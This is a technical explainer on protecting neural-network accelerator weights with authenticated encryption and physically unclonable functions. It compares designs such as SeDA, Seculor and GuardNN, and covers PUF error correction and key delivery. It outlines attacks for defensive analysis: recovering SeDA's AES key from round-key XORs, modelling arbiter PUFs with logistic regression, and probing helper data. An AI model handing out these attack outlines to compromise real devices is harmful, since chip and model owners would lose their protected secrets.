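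Smaller authentication blocks mean an accelerator reads less unneeded data but more tags. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an accelerator reads one tile of a previous layer's results. If each block is a whole tile of the earlier layer, the accelerator reads 48 data elements and 2 tags. If those tiles are cut into slices, it reads 24 elements and 3 tags. If the blocks are drawn to fit both layers' tiles, it reads only 20 elements and 2 tags.

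*SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looks for a good compromise before the network runs. The program tries every possible size and orientation of the authentication blocks and calculates the extra traffic for each. Because the best choice for one layer may be bad for the next, it then searches over several layers together. It uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a schedule and sometimes accepts a worse one early in the search to avoid settling too soon. In the thesis, Lee reports that the resulting schedules were up to 33% faster than those from conventional methods and up to 50% better on energy multiplied by running time. Both figures compare the schedules with other schedules for a protected accelerator, not with an unprotected one.

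Obsidian extends this kind of search to chips that also disguise their memory traffic. Banerjee and colleagues point out that fetching the rest of a large block is not always wasteful, because the accelerator may use those data later in the layer, and their program takes this into account. Compared with an existing protected design, the first stage of its search reduced running time by 20.5% for a datacentre accelerator and 8.4% for an edge device.

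SeDA removes nearly all the tags from memory. The accelerator still computes a tag for each block, but it XORs all the tags in a layer together and compares only the result with a stored value. A network with 32 layers and 8-byte tags would need to store only 256 bytes of tags for its weights, which easily fit on the chip.

Combining tags with XOR could let an attacker swap two blocks in a layer without changing the combined tag, because XOR gives the same result in any order. Xuan and colleagues prevent this by including each block's address and position when computing its tag. The accelerator must also include each block's tag exactly once, because two identical tags cancel out under XOR. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token would need a separate combined tag for each group of weights it can select.

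The February 2026 follow-up adds a rule for choosing the block size so that every tile edge falls on a block edge. Along each dimension, the block width is the greatest common divisor of the width of the overlap between two tiles and the widths of the parts of each tile outside it. For example, if tiles 8 and 6 elements wide overlap by 2, the parts outside the overlap are 6 and 4 wide, so the blocks are 2 wide.

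Seculor, the design in the November 2026 paper, uses blocks that fit both layers and one tag per layer. The accelerator can check the combined tag only after reading the whole layer, so it starts computing with unverified data. If the check fails, it stops and discards the results. Xuan and colleagues argue that this is safe because an attacker outside the chip never sees the unverified data. This holds only if the chip withholds its final answer until the last check succeeds. Otherwise, an attacker flipping bits would get an answer from every attempt.

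Most of this work matters more for intermediate results than for weights. Consecutive layers may tile the same results differently, but only one layer normally uses a given weight, so the owner can store the weights in the order the accelerator will read them and choose the blocks to match. Xuan and colleagues note that their method gives little benefit for fully connected layers, in which every input affects every output, because their tiles do not overlap. Language models consist largely of such layers, so simple tags on large blocks may be enough for them.

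### How much AES does the chip need?

An AES engine works on 16 bytes at a time, so the chip needs enough engines to keep up with the memory. For example, the language model from the first section needs 3.5 GB of weights for every token, so at 10 tokens per second the chip reads 35 GB per second. A fully pipelined engine starts a new 16-byte block every cycle without waiting for the previous one to finish, so at 1 GHz it produces 16 GB of keystream per second. Two engines would produce 32 GB per second, which is slightly too little, so the chip needs three.

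Smaller engines take longer to process each piece, so the chip needs more of them. The table applies the engine specifications from the February 2026 paper by Xuan and colleagues to this example. Area is in logic gates, and the power figures assume that the engines process only the 35 GB per second that the model needs.

| AES engine | Cycles per 16 bytes | Engines needed | Total gates | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
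| Pipelined | 1 | 3 | 236,000 | 0.36 W |
| Parallel | 11 | 25 | 230,000 | 0.43 W |
| Serial | 336 | 735 | 2.2 million | 1.68 W |

The smallest engine is the worst choice here, although it would suit a device that reads very little data. The other two need almost the same area, roughly a million transistors each at about four transistors per gate, compared with some 400 million for 8 MB of SRAM.

Computing the tags requires separate circuits. Seculor uses a common method, GHASH, and its GHASH unit takes 8 cycles and 82.4 picojoules for each 16 bytes. The chip in the example would need 18 of these units, which would have about 175,000 gates in total and use another 0.18 W.

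SeDA is designed to avoid the area and power that extra AES engines need. It runs AES once for a large block, then XORs the output with a different round key for each 16-byte piece to make a separate keystream. AES derives these round keys from its main key for the successive steps of the cipher. In simulations, the engine's area and power hardly rose as the required bandwidth increased.

This differs from standard counter mode and has a serious weakness. If two neighbouring pieces contain the same data, such as zeros, and use consecutive round keys, XORing their ciphertexts cancels the data and the shared AES output, leaving the XOR of the two round keys. In AES with a 128-bit key, a round key consists of four words, and a public rule calculates each one from earlier words. Because of that rule, three of the four words in the XOR result are words of the later round key, and the attacker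 can work out that key's remaining word by reversing a table lookup. With one complete round key, the attacker can run the rule backwards to get the main key and decrypt the whole model.

The February 2026 version uses combinations of round keys, so this exact shortcut may not work. Xuan and colleagues still defend it partly by arguing that round keys are statistically independent, but that argument is weak because a public rule links the keys. SeDA's savings on AES engines are therefore not evidence that secure encryption can use so little hardware. The problem does not affect SeDA's method of combining tags, which would also work with standard engines.

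### Measured costs

The next table compares the designs. The two figures in each range for simulated designs are for the datacentre and phone accelerators. "Intel-style" means the protection Intel developed for SGX, which keeps counters and an integrity tree in external memory.

| Design | Method | Compared with | Slowdown | Extra memory traffic | Area and energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN, encryption only | FPGA | No protection | 0.2% to 3.1% | None | 8.2% more lookup tables per AES engine |
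| GuardNN with tags | Simulation | No protection | About 5% | 2.4% | AES estimated at 0.3% of area and 1.8% of power |
| Intel-style, 64-byte blocks | Simulation | No protection | 21% to 22% | 28% to 30% | 30% to 31% more memory energy |
| MGX-style, 64-byte blocks | Simulation | No protection | 11% | 13% | 13% to 14% more memory energy |
| MGX-style, 512-byte blocks | Simulation | No protection | 2.9% to 4.3% | About 9% to 10% | 9% to 10% more memory energy |
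| SeDA | Simulation | No protection | Under 1% | 0.03% to 0.12% | Under 1.6% more memory energy |
| Lee's edge design | Implemented design | No protection | Under 4% | — | 8.1% of area, 16.5% more energy per multiply-and-add |
| Seculor | Modelling | Other protected designs | 50.2% better performance on average | 91.2% less for tags | Up to 37.9% less energy overhead |

The GuardNN prototype is the only design in the table with FPGA measurements, and it did not use tags. Hua and colleagues added encryption to CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator, and ran four image classifiers, which slowed by at most 3.1%. Most of the slowdown occurred because the three AES engines could not always keep up with the memory, and a fourth would reduce the worst case to 1.9%. Each engine adds 8.2% to the accelerator's lookup tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA, so three add about a quarter. An FPGA runs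 slowly, at 200 MHz in this case, so it needs more engines than a custom chip would for the same bandwidth.

Their simulations included tags and a wider range of networks. Intel-style protection increased memory traffic by 35.3% and running time by 25%, while GuardNN increased traffic by 2.4%. The paper gives GuardNN's average slowdown as 1.05%, but this looks like a misprint for 1.05 times the unprotected running time, a 5% slowdown, because the paper elsewhere gives 5% for VGG, one of the networks tested.

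The SeDA follow-up reports an 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency, which appears to refer only to the extra memory energy that protection uses. On the phone accelerator, MGX-style protection with 64-byte blocks used 12.9% more memory energy than no protection, and the new design used at most 1.6% more. Going from 12.9% to 1.6% cuts the overhead by 87.6%, but the memory's total energy use would fall by about 10%.

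Seculor's 50.2% improvement is also relative to other protected designs, so it does not measure how much slower the chip is than an unprotected one. Xuan and colleagues found that doubling the memory bandwidth hardly helped, because the encryption engine had become the bottleneck.

None of these evaluations includes a language model generating text one token at a time. Hua and colleagues included BERT, an older language model, but BERT processes all the words of a passage at once, so it uses each weight it fetches for many words. If tags add 12.5% to the traffic, the example model's limit of 17 tokens per second would fall to about 15, and with 30% more traffic it would fall to about 13. With one tag per layer, it would stay at 17.

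### Where encryption is a burden

Encryption uses little energy compared with reading DRAM. The pipelined AES engine uses 165 picojoules for 16 bytes. Fetching those bytes takes 2,600 to 5,200 picojoules by the DRAM figures in the first section, so AES adds 3% to 6%. Those figures describe an older generation of chips, and the percentage is higher with newer memory because it uses less energy.

The energy used for decryption is more noticeable when compared with that of the arithmetic. Sixteen bytes hold 32 four-bit weights, so decryption takes about 5 picojoules per weight, roughly as much as an arithmetic operation. A convolutional network spreads this energy over many operations. In the example layer from the previous section, each filter slides over 784 positions, so the accelerator can decrypt a weight once and use it 784 times. When a language model generates one reply at a time, the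 accelerator has to decrypt every weight again for each token.

The share of power used for decryption also depends on the device's power budget. GuardNN's estimate that AES would use 1.8% of the power is for the TPU v1, a 75-watt chip that reads up to 34 GB per second, almost the same rate as the example model. Hua and colleagues calculate that this chip would need 344 small, low-power AES engines, which together would use about 1.3 W. In a phone accelerator with a 5 W budget, the same engines would use about a quarter of the power. The more efficient pipelined engines would use about 7% of that budget, or 11% with the GHASH units.

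Lee's thesis gives the most relevant figures for such devices because it describes an accelerator designed for phones and edge hardware. The slowdown was under 4%, but each multiply-and-add used 16.5% more energy. That increase is significant for a battery-powered device that runs a network continuously, which is why researchers are interested in generating keystream with less energy and in encrypting only some of the weights. Researchers are still working on the problem, including Lee, Das and colleagues (2026) in *Securing DNN Acceleration From Off-Chip Memory Vulnerabilities With Low-Overhead Authenticated Encryption*.

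Designers who can do without tags can use AES-XTS, a standard mode that passes the data themselves through the cipher and uses the address to make each location's ciphertext different. Synopsys' *Securing Every Memory Path* advertises AES-XTS encryption inside the DRAM controller that adds as little as two cycles of delay. XTS has no counter, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext, but this matters little for weights that never change. Altering one bit of the ciphertext scrambles a whole 16-byte block, so an attacker cannot flip a chosen bit of a weight. The attacker can still damage the network, because without tags the chip cannot detect the change.

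## How does a physical unclonable function give a chip a secret?

An accelerator that decrypts its own weights needs a key that is available every time the device starts and that nobody can read from the board. The conventional solution is to write the key into fuses or flash inside the chip at the factory. A chip with a physical unclonable function (PUF) rebuilds the same key at each startup instead of storing it, using a circuit that measures tiny manufacturing differences between its transistors.

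### How a memory cell produces a bit

One widely used type, the SRAM PUF, is a block of ordinary on-chip memory. Each SRAM cell holds its bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that output the opposite of their input. If the first inverter outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and that 0 keeps the first at 1. The opposite arrangement is just as stable. When the power comes on, the cell has to settle into one of these two states before anything has been written to it.

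The transistors in a cell's two inverters differ slightly in threshold voltage, the voltage at which they switch on. This imbalance pushes most cells into the same state at every power-up, whereas electrical noise would decide the state if the inverters were identical. The differences arise by chance, so two chips from the same production line give different patterns.

Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2015), in *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation*, describe a simple model of this. Each cell has a fixed imbalance *v*, and each power-up adds fresh noise *n*. The cell gives a 1 if *v* + *n* is greater than a threshold *T*, and a 0 otherwise. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the chance that a reading differs from the cell's usual value is:

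*P* = Φ(−|*v* − *T*| / *σ*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cell whose imbalance is two standard deviations from the threshold flips in 2.3% of readings, and one that is four away flips in about 0.003%. Most cells are therefore very stable, while a few near the threshold read as 0 or 1 with almost equal probability.

In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) tested this on 16 Arduino boards, powering up each one about 11 million times over two years. At the start, 85.9% of the cells gave the same value in 1,000 consecutive readings.

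The chip must read the start-up values of its SRAM cells before anything overwrites them. *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) found usable start-up values on two microcontrollers, but a third chip, the Zynq 7010, filled its SRAM with fixed values as it booted. The PUF must also be inside the trusted chip. Some researchers have built PUFs from the start-up values of DRAM, but if the DRAM is a separate chip, those values cross the bus that the attacker can probe.

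### Weak and strong PUFs

Researchers call the input to a PUF a challenge and the output a response. For an SRAM PUF, the challenge is a memory address and the response is the start-up value at that address. The size of the memory limits the number of challenges, so anyone who could read all the start-up values could copy them into a table. This limit makes an SRAM PUF a "weak" PUF, which means that it has few responses, not that they are easy to guess.

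A strong PUF has far too many challenge-response pairs to list. The standard example is the arbiter PUF, in which two signals race along parallel paths through a series of stages, commonly 64. Each bit of the challenge determines whether one stage passes the signals straight through or swaps their paths. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. A 64-stage PUF has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges.

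Strong PUFs are mainly meant for authentication. A server records some challenge-response pairs in advance, later sends the device one of the challenges, and checks the response. Decrypting weights requires only one fixed secret that stays on the chip, so a weak PUF is enough.

### Measuring the quality of the bits

Engineers judge a PUF by four properties:

- **Reliability** is how closely repeated readings of one chip agree. Its opposite is the bit error rate, the share of bits that differ from the reference reading.
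- **Uniqueness** is the share of bits that differ between two chips given the same challenge. The ideal is 50%, as for two unrelated random strings.
- **Bias** is an unequal share of ones and zeros.
- **Entropy** measures how hard the bits are to guess. The cautious version, min-entropy, is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest value. A fair bit has a min-entropy of 1, and a bit that is 1 in 62.7% of cases has 0.67.

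The largest comparison of PUF types in the table below is from *PUFs*, by Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues. They tested five types of PUF on each of 96 custom chips, at temperatures from −40 °C to 85 °C and supply voltages 10% above and below normal. Their 2012 conference presentation, also titled *PUFs*, gives the summary figures.

| SRAM PUF measure | Ideal | 16 Arduino boards | 96 custom chips |
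|---|---|---|---|
| Bit error rate | 0% | 2.5%, rising to 3.0% after two years | Under 7% on average over all conditions |
| Difference between chips | 50% | 46.8% | About 50% |
| Share of ones | 50% | 62.7% | Close to 50% |
| Min-entropy per bit | 1 | 0.65 | Over 0.8 |

The Arduino error rate is lower partly because Wang and colleagues took all their readings at room temperature. The rate rose during the test because a transistor's threshold voltage increases while it is switched on, which gradually brings an unbalanced cell closer to balance. Earlier tests, which used heat and high voltage to speed up ageing, predicted faster deterioration. Wang and colleagues work for Intrinsic-ID, which sells SRAM PUFs, but their long test under normal conditions is still better evidence than the accelerated tests of how a device ages in everyday use.

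Sixteen boards are too few for a precise entropy estimate. In 16 tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up about 60% of the time on average, so the same method would give even perfectly random cells a min-entropy of about 0.75. *PUF for the Commons* (2023), which also examined SRAM start-up values, reports an estimate of about 0.749 after more than 125 samples and stresses the need for large samples. The excess of ones on the Arduino boards is a clearer problem, because it alone limits the min-entropy to 0.67.

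### Strong PUFs and machine learning

The arbiter PUFs on the 96 chips were reliable but very easy to predict, with an entropy of less than 1%. Katzenbeisser and colleagues attribute this to how delays add up. If two challenges differ only in the last bit, the signals take the same route through 63 of the 64 stages, so someone who has seen one response can usually guess the other.

Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, give the formula for the response:

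*r* = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₄*x*₆₄)

Each *w* is the fixed difference in delay between the two paths at one stage. Each *x* is +1 or −1, depending on whether the challenge swaps the paths an even or odd number of times from that stage to the end. An attacker who knows the challenges can calculate every *x*, so only the 64 values of *w* must be estimated from observed responses. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can do this easily. Edmonds and Tehranipoor (2020), in *Attacks on Lightweight Hardware-Based Security Primitives*, cite an experiment in which logistic regression predicted 99% of the responses of a 64-bit arbiter PUF.

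Designers responded by making the formula less linear. An XOR arbiter PUF sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and XORs their responses. *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)* (Ferens, Dushku and Kosta, 2025), a review of 222 papers, reports that logistic regression becomes ineffective against this design, but neural networks can model it with more data. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* (Wisiol, Thapaliya and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of challenge-response pairs required by a factor of ten, both in simulation and on real chips. Another variant, the Interpose PUF, appeared in 2018 and was broken by 2020. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) proposes a countermeasure to its own attack, but the extra circuitry is large compared with the PUF.

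Other defences hide the relationship between challenge and response. In one experiment that Edmonds and Tehranipoor describe, the PUF inverted its responses at random half the time. This cut the accuracy of logistic regression from 99% to 55%, but a different algorithm still reached 78%. Three types of attack on a lattice-based PUF reached only 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, after training on a million challenge-response pairs. This PUF feeds a secret from the hardware into a cryptographic decryption function, so its resistance comes mainly from the cryptography, as it would in a chip that combined a weak PUF with a cipher.

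Failed attacks are weak evidence that a PUF design is secure, because a suitable attack on a new design may not exist yet. Fei and colleagues also point out that PUFs have passed standard randomness tests and still fallen to machine learning. They propose calculating how predictable a design is without training an attack on it. Their program simulates a million PUFs with random delays, groups those that give the same responses to the known challenges, and checks how far the members of each group agree on new challenges. For an arbiter PUF with three stages, three known challenge-response pairs are enough to predict another response correctly just over 70% of the time.

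This method should work best when the attacker has few pairs. Twenty responses can form about a million patterns, so the simulated PUFs would rarely match each other on the thousands of pairs a real attacker might collect.

All these attacks require the attacker to observe the PUF's responses. A chip that uses an SRAM PUF only to make an internal key never reveals them, but the attacks could matter for a design that used a strong PUF's responses directly as keystream.

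### Enrolment and helper data

A key has to be exactly right, because a single wrong bit makes AES produce noise instead of weights. The start-up pattern always contains some errors, so the chip needs a way to correct them without storing the correct pattern. The usual method is the code-offset construction, which begins with enrolment, a one-time measurement in a secure place:

1. The manufacturer powers up the chip several times and takes each cell's most common value as the reference.
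2. A random number generator produces a secret, and an error-correcting code adds redundancy to it. The simplest code repeats each bit several times.
3. The manufacturer XORs the encoded secret with the reference pattern. The result is the helper data, which can be stored in ordinary flash outside the chip.
4. The manufacturer permanently disables the connection that gave access to the raw pattern.

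At each later startup, the chip reads its cells again and XORs their values with the helper data. This gives the encoded secret with a few errors, which the chip corrects.

Suppose seven cells have the reference pattern 1011001 and the secret bit is 1, encoded as 1111111. XORing the two gives the helper data 0100110. On a later start, the fourth cell flips and the pattern is 1010001. XORing this with the helper data gives 1110111, and a majority vote recovers the 1.

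The chip then hashes the corrected bits, which compresses a long, partly predictable string into a shorter one that is close to uniformly random. Hashing does not add entropy, so a 256-bit key needs at least 256 bits of entropy in the input. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026) recommends a standard key-derivation function, such as HKDF, which also takes a label describing the key's purpose. By using different labels, the chip can derive independent keys from one PUF secret for decrypting weights and for checking authentication tags.

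### How many cells does a key need?

Assume that each cell has a 5% chance of error, independently of the others, and that the code repeats each key bit in seven cells. The majority vote fails if at least four of the seven are wrong:

*P*(bit fails) = Σ C(7, *k*) × 0.05*ᵏ* × 0.95⁷⁻*ᵏ*, for *k* = 4 to 7, ≈ 0.00019

C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cells from seven. A 256-bit key uses 1,792 cells and is correct only if all 256 votes succeed:

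*P*(key fails) = 1 − (1 − *P*(bit fails))²⁵⁶ ≈ 4.8%

The accelerator would therefore be unable to read its model on about one start in 21. Delvaux and colleagues give one failure in a million as a common target. The next table applies their formulas to several ways of making the same key, again assuming a 5% error rate.

| Error correction | Cells | Chance that the key fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each bit in 7 cells | 1,792 | 4.8% |
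| Each bit in 21 cells | 5,376 | 0.3 in a million |
| Golay code, then each bit in 5 cells | 2,640 | 0.4 in a million |
| One large BCH code | 1,023 | 0.9 in a million |

The Golay code turns 12 bits into 24 and corrects up to three errors among them. It works well with a short repetition code because the majority votes remove most of the errors and the Golay code corrects the few that remain. The BCH code corrects up to 87 errors in 1,023 bits and leaves room for a 348-bit secret. It uses the fewest cells, but decoding such a long code takes more complicated circuitry, so designers often split the data among smaller codes. Even 5,376 cells are less than 0.01% of an 8 MB SRAM, so decoder size matters more than the number of cells.

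Real cells differ in their error rates. A chip with many cells near the threshold will fail more often than average, and will keep doing so because the same cells are always unstable. Delvaux and colleagues warn that an average failure rate can hide these bad chips, which the manufacturer may have to reject.

Reading the cells several times and taking the majority value helps with cells that seldom flip, but does little for cells that flip half the time. The alternative is to leave out unstable cells. *DUFT* (Imam, Zafar and Munir, 2026) does this with a stability mask, a list of the cells that were stable at enrolment. The paper treats the mask as safe to store or send openly because it does not contain the cells' values.

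Delvaux and colleagues show that this kind of selection can still reduce security if the cells are biased. When most cells start as 1, the very stable cells are even more likely to do so. By their formula, at the Arduino boards' level of bias, discarding the least stable 36% of cells would raise the share of ones from 63% to 68%.

### How helper data can reveal key bits

With unbiased cells, the helper data show which cells in a group have the same value but not what that value is. In the earlier example, the attacker can work out from 0100110 that the pattern was either 0100110 or its opposite, 1011001. If both are equally likely, the secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

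If the cells are biased, one of the two patterns is more likely than the other. When most cells start as 1, the attacker should guess 1011001, the pattern with more ones. This guess correctly gives the secret bit as 1.

Delvaux and colleagues derived an exact formula for this leak. With seven cells per bit and 62.7% ones, the attacker guesses each bit correctly 76% of the time, which leaves 0.39 bits of min-entropy per key bit. A 256-bit key would then have about 101 bits of min-entropy, and a 128-bit key about 51. Hashing the secret afterwards does not help, because the attacker can hash each guess too.

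Maes, van der Leest and colleagues (2015), in *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs*, studied how to prevent this. They examined a generator that combines eightfold repetition with a Golay code and makes a reliable 128-bit key even with 15% errors. It starts with 52 more secret bits than the key needs, to allow for leakage. That margin is enough only if the share of ones is between 41.8% and 58.2%, and the Arduino boards would fall outside that range.

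Adding more spare bits hardly widens the range, so Maes and colleagues remove the bias before creating the helper data. The simplest method, which dates back to John von Neumann, takes the cells in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and keeps the first bit of 01 or 10. As long as the cells are independent, 01 and 10 are equally likely whatever the bias.

This wastes many cells, since the chip needs 5,334 to produce 1,000 unbiased bits when 30% of cells read as one. A version that keeps both bits of each pair needs 2,794, and reusing some of the discarded pairs reduces the number further. However, the proofs that these methods leak nothing cover only bias, so correlations between neighbouring cells could still leak information. The three methods that use the fewest cells are also unsafe if the manufacturer enrols the same chip more than once, because unstable cells change which pairs survive each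 time. Maes and colleagues offer a repeatable version that marks pairs as erased instead of discarding them, but it needs a better error-correcting code.

An attacker with access to the flash can also change the helper data and see whether the device still starts. If the helper data lists the stable cells, the attacker can replace one cell's position in the list with another's. A rise in the failure rate suggests that the two cells have different values, and repeating this with other cells can reveal nearly the whole pattern. The chip therefore needs to detect altered helper data as well as altered weights.

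### Why not store the key?

Delvaux and colleagues give two main arguments for PUFs. The first is cost, because flash needs a special transistor that ordinary chip manufacturing does not include, while SRAM is already on the chip. The second is that a key in flash or fuses remains in the chip when the power is off. Shamsoshoara, Korenda and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)-based Security Solutions*, note that an attacker may be able to read a key stored this way with an electron microscope. A PUF key exists in digital form only while the device is running.

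The cost argument for a PUF is weaker in a large accelerator than in a cheap sensor. A PUF needs a decoder, enrolment and external storage for helper data, whereas a fuse-based key needs only a few hundred fuses. The security argument depends on how hard it is to attack the chip while it is running, when the key must be in a register and the PUF may leak through side channels. The choice between a PUF and fuses makes no difference against an attacker who can only probe the board.

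A PUF must produce the same values each time, unlike a true random number generator, which uses a physical process to produce new, unpredictable ones. Some designs need both. GuardNN, for example, needs a new memory key for each session, and a key taken straight from a PUF would never change.

The same SRAM can serve as both a PUF and a source of randomness, because its unstable cells provide fresh noise. Wang and colleagues measured 0.03 bits of this noise per cell, so one reading of 1 KB of SRAM contains about 250 bits of new randomness. Ageing increased the noise by 19% but also made the PUF less reliable.

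### Delivering the model to each device

Every chip has a different PUF key, so one device cannot decrypt a model encrypted with another's key. The owner can encrypt a separate copy for each device, but for a million phones and a 3.5 GB model, that means producing and distributing 3.5 petabytes of different ciphertext.

The alternative is to encrypt the model once with a shared model key, then encrypt, or "wrap", that key separately with each device's PUF key. Delvaux and colleagues describe this as a trivial way to give a PUF-equipped chip any key its owner chooses. Every phone downloads the same 3.5 GB file and its own wrapped key, which is about 48 bytes including an authentication tag. When the phone starts, the accelerator rebuilds its PUF key, unwraps the model key and uses it to decrypt the weights as they arrive.

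In both cases, an attacker who extracts the key from one chip gets the whole model. With a shared key, the attacker can also publish 32 bytes that let anyone decrypt the common file. The owner can limit the damage by using a new model key for each version, but the attacker can unwrap those keys too until the owner identifies the compromised device and stops sending it new ones.

The owner also needs a way to encrypt a model key for a chip whose secret never leaves it. The manufacturer can record every PUF key at enrolment, but that database would be a valuable target for attackers. Alternatively, the chip can use its PUF secret to generate a public and a private key. Anyone can then encrypt a model key with the public key, and only that chip can decrypt it. Delvaux and colleagues caution that generating such keys may take a lot of resources on a small device. The manufacturer must also certify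 which public keys belong to genuine chips, or an attacker could submit their own public key and obtain the model key.

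## Is PUF-based randomness an alternative to encryption?

Isakov and colleagues presented the protection in their 2018 Trusted Inference Engine as "power-efficient obfuscation as an alternative to encryption", and later explained that its secret comes from a PUF. Whether the design avoids encryption depends on what the chip does with the PUF's output. XORing the PUF's bits directly with the weights would take far more bits than a chip can supply. Expanding the bits with a secure generator first would be encryption. If the bits only choose how the weights are scrambled, the protection is only as strong as the scrambling method, however random the choice. In none of these cases does the PUF make decryption more efficient.

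### The Trusted Inference Engine

The chip reads its PUF at startup to get a seed, a short secret number. A generator on the chip expands the seed into a long run of random-looking bits. As protected weights arrive from memory, the chip uses these bits to restore them, most likely by XOR, and passes the restored weights to the arithmetic units. Isakov and colleagues assume in their 2019 survey that an attacker can tamper with the device but can't probe the inside of the chip.

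The chip also contains a Programmable Usage Controller, which is meant to stop attackers from copying the model by sending it queries and training a substitute on the answers. Encryption can't prevent this, because the attacker uses the device normally and never needs the weights. A controller on the chip is harder to bypass than one in software, which an attacker could avoid by driving the accelerator's wires directly. But it still has to distinguish attackers from ordinary users. A camera that classifies 30 frames per second makes about 2.6 million queries a day, so a simple limit on queries would have to be very high. The 2019 survey mentions a detector, Prada, that looks for suspicious patterns in the queries and caught every attack in its tests without false alarms. Attackers can evade it by mixing in ordinary queries, but this slows them down.

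The designers have described the generator's security inconsistently. In the survey, they describe it as an alternative to "power-hungry but more secure encryption". In a talk the same year, Isakov and colleagues called it a cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator, which means that someone who has seen any practical amount of the output, but not the seed, can't predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. A stream cipher XORs data with the output of such a generator, so the engine uses encryption if the talk's description is correct. But if encryption is more secure, as the survey says, the generator may not be cryptographically secure.

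Perhaps they use "encryption" to mean AES and expect a lower-power generator to have a smaller margin of safety. The 2018 abstract, the survey and the talk don't name the generator or give power figures, so the claimed power saving can only be judged from other designs.

### Using PUF bits directly

Design & Reuse's *PUF*, an industry article, describes mixing a device's data with its PUF value before storing them in an external memory chip. A thief can't simply copy the stored data to another device and use them, because that device has a different PUF. But the PUF must supply enough bits to keep the data secret from someone who analyses them.

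A one-time pad is a keystream that is truly random, as long as the data and never reused. No amount of computing can break it. The language model from the first section, with 7 billion weights of 4 bits each, would need a pad of 28 billion bits. An accelerator with 8 MB of SRAM has about 64 million cells, so it would have to use each cell's start-up value more than 400 times. An attacker who knew the right 8 MB of the weights, or 0.2% of the model, could work out every start-up value and decrypt the rest.

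Error correction makes the shortage worse. The Golay arrangement in the previous section used about ten cells for each reliable key bit, so a full pad would take roughly 36 GB of SRAM. A chip with a tenth of that much SRAM could hold the weights themselves and wouldn't need external memory. But without error correction, at the 2.5% error rate of the Arduino boards, nearly one 4-bit weight in ten would have at least one wrong bit.

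In-memory computing comes closer to making this work, because each weight sits in its own cells, which have their own start-up values. Lee and colleagues cite *P3M* (2019) as a scheme that uses these values as secrets, and class it among methods that are more efficient but less secure than generating secrets with a stream cipher. If the model is bigger than the array, the chip also runs out of cells and has to reuse secrets.

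A strong PUF can supply enough bits to mask every weight, but an attacker who knows some of the weights may be able to predict the rest of the bits. A 64-stage arbiter PUF has 2⁶⁴ challenges, so the chip could use each memory address as a challenge and XOR the responses with the weights. However, all those responses depend on only 64 delay values. The attacker can XOR the known weights with their ciphertext to get the PUF's responses, and read the matching challenges from the addresses on the bus. The attacker can then train a logistic regression model on these pairs. If the model predicts 99% of the remaining bits correctly, as in the experiment described in the previous section, the attacker gets about 96% of the other 4-bit weights exactly right.

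### Using the PUF as a seed

With a secure generator, the chip needs a seed of only 128 or 256 reliable PUF bits instead of billions, and a few thousand SRAM cells can provide it. An attacker then has to guess the seed or find a flaw in the generator. Even an attacker who knows half the weights, and therefore half the keystream, learns nothing useful about the other half.

The generator has to be designed for this purpose, because bits can look random and still be easy to predict. A linear feedback shift register, which makes each new bit by XORing a few old ones, needs very little hardware, and its output passes many statistical tests. But a standard algorithm can reconstruct a 128-bit register from 256 consecutive output bits, so an attacker who knew 64 neighbouring 4-bit weights could calculate the rest of the keystream.

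If the generator is good, this design is a stream cipher with a different key on each device. The PUF supplies the key, which ties the stored model to one chip. SCCH (2024), an Austrian research centre, similarly reports that a model protected by its copy-protection method for industrial machines gives different results on a cloned machine. A key stored in fuses would tie the model to the chip in the same way and use the same energy per weight.

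### Using the PUF to choose a scramble

*Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) proposes protecting weights with a method from image encryption, controlled by a PUF key. The method permutes the weights (changes their order) and diffuses them (makes each stored value depend on others). The model's provider applies it to each layer separately, so the device can reverse it one layer at a time. The paper argues that this takes less computation than "number theory-based" encryption such as AES. But AES doesn't rely on number theory in the way that public-key encryption does. It also works by substituting and mixing values, over at least ten rounds, and it has withstood decades of attempts to break it. A similar method with fewer steps may well be faster, but it needs evidence that those steps are enough to keep the weights secure.

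A long PUF key doesn't protect the weights if the scrambling it controls is weak. Suppose a 256-bit key selects the order of eight blocks of weights. The blocks have only 40,320 possible orders, so a computer can try them all without the key. Reordering a thousand columns gives far too many possibilities to try, but an attacker can still read the values in each column and look for clues to the order. *A Lightweight PUF-Based Weights Obfuscation Technique for Secure In-Memory AI Inference* (Parrini, Kar and colleagues) applies PUF-based obfuscation to in-memory computing, where decrypting the weights before use would undo much of the benefit of keeping them in place.

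The permute-and-diffuse design may have a simpler weakness, because it stores each layer's output in external memory. Unless the chip encrypts these outputs too, an attacker can record them and try to solve for the weights, as described earlier. Scrambling the stored weights doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to read them.

### Where the power saving comes from

The chip reads its PUF once at startup but must generate keystream for every weight it fetches, so a low-power design needs a low-power keystream generator. Lee and colleagues similarly conclude that for in-memory accelerators that XOR their weights with secrets, the main overhead is generating secrets as large as the model.

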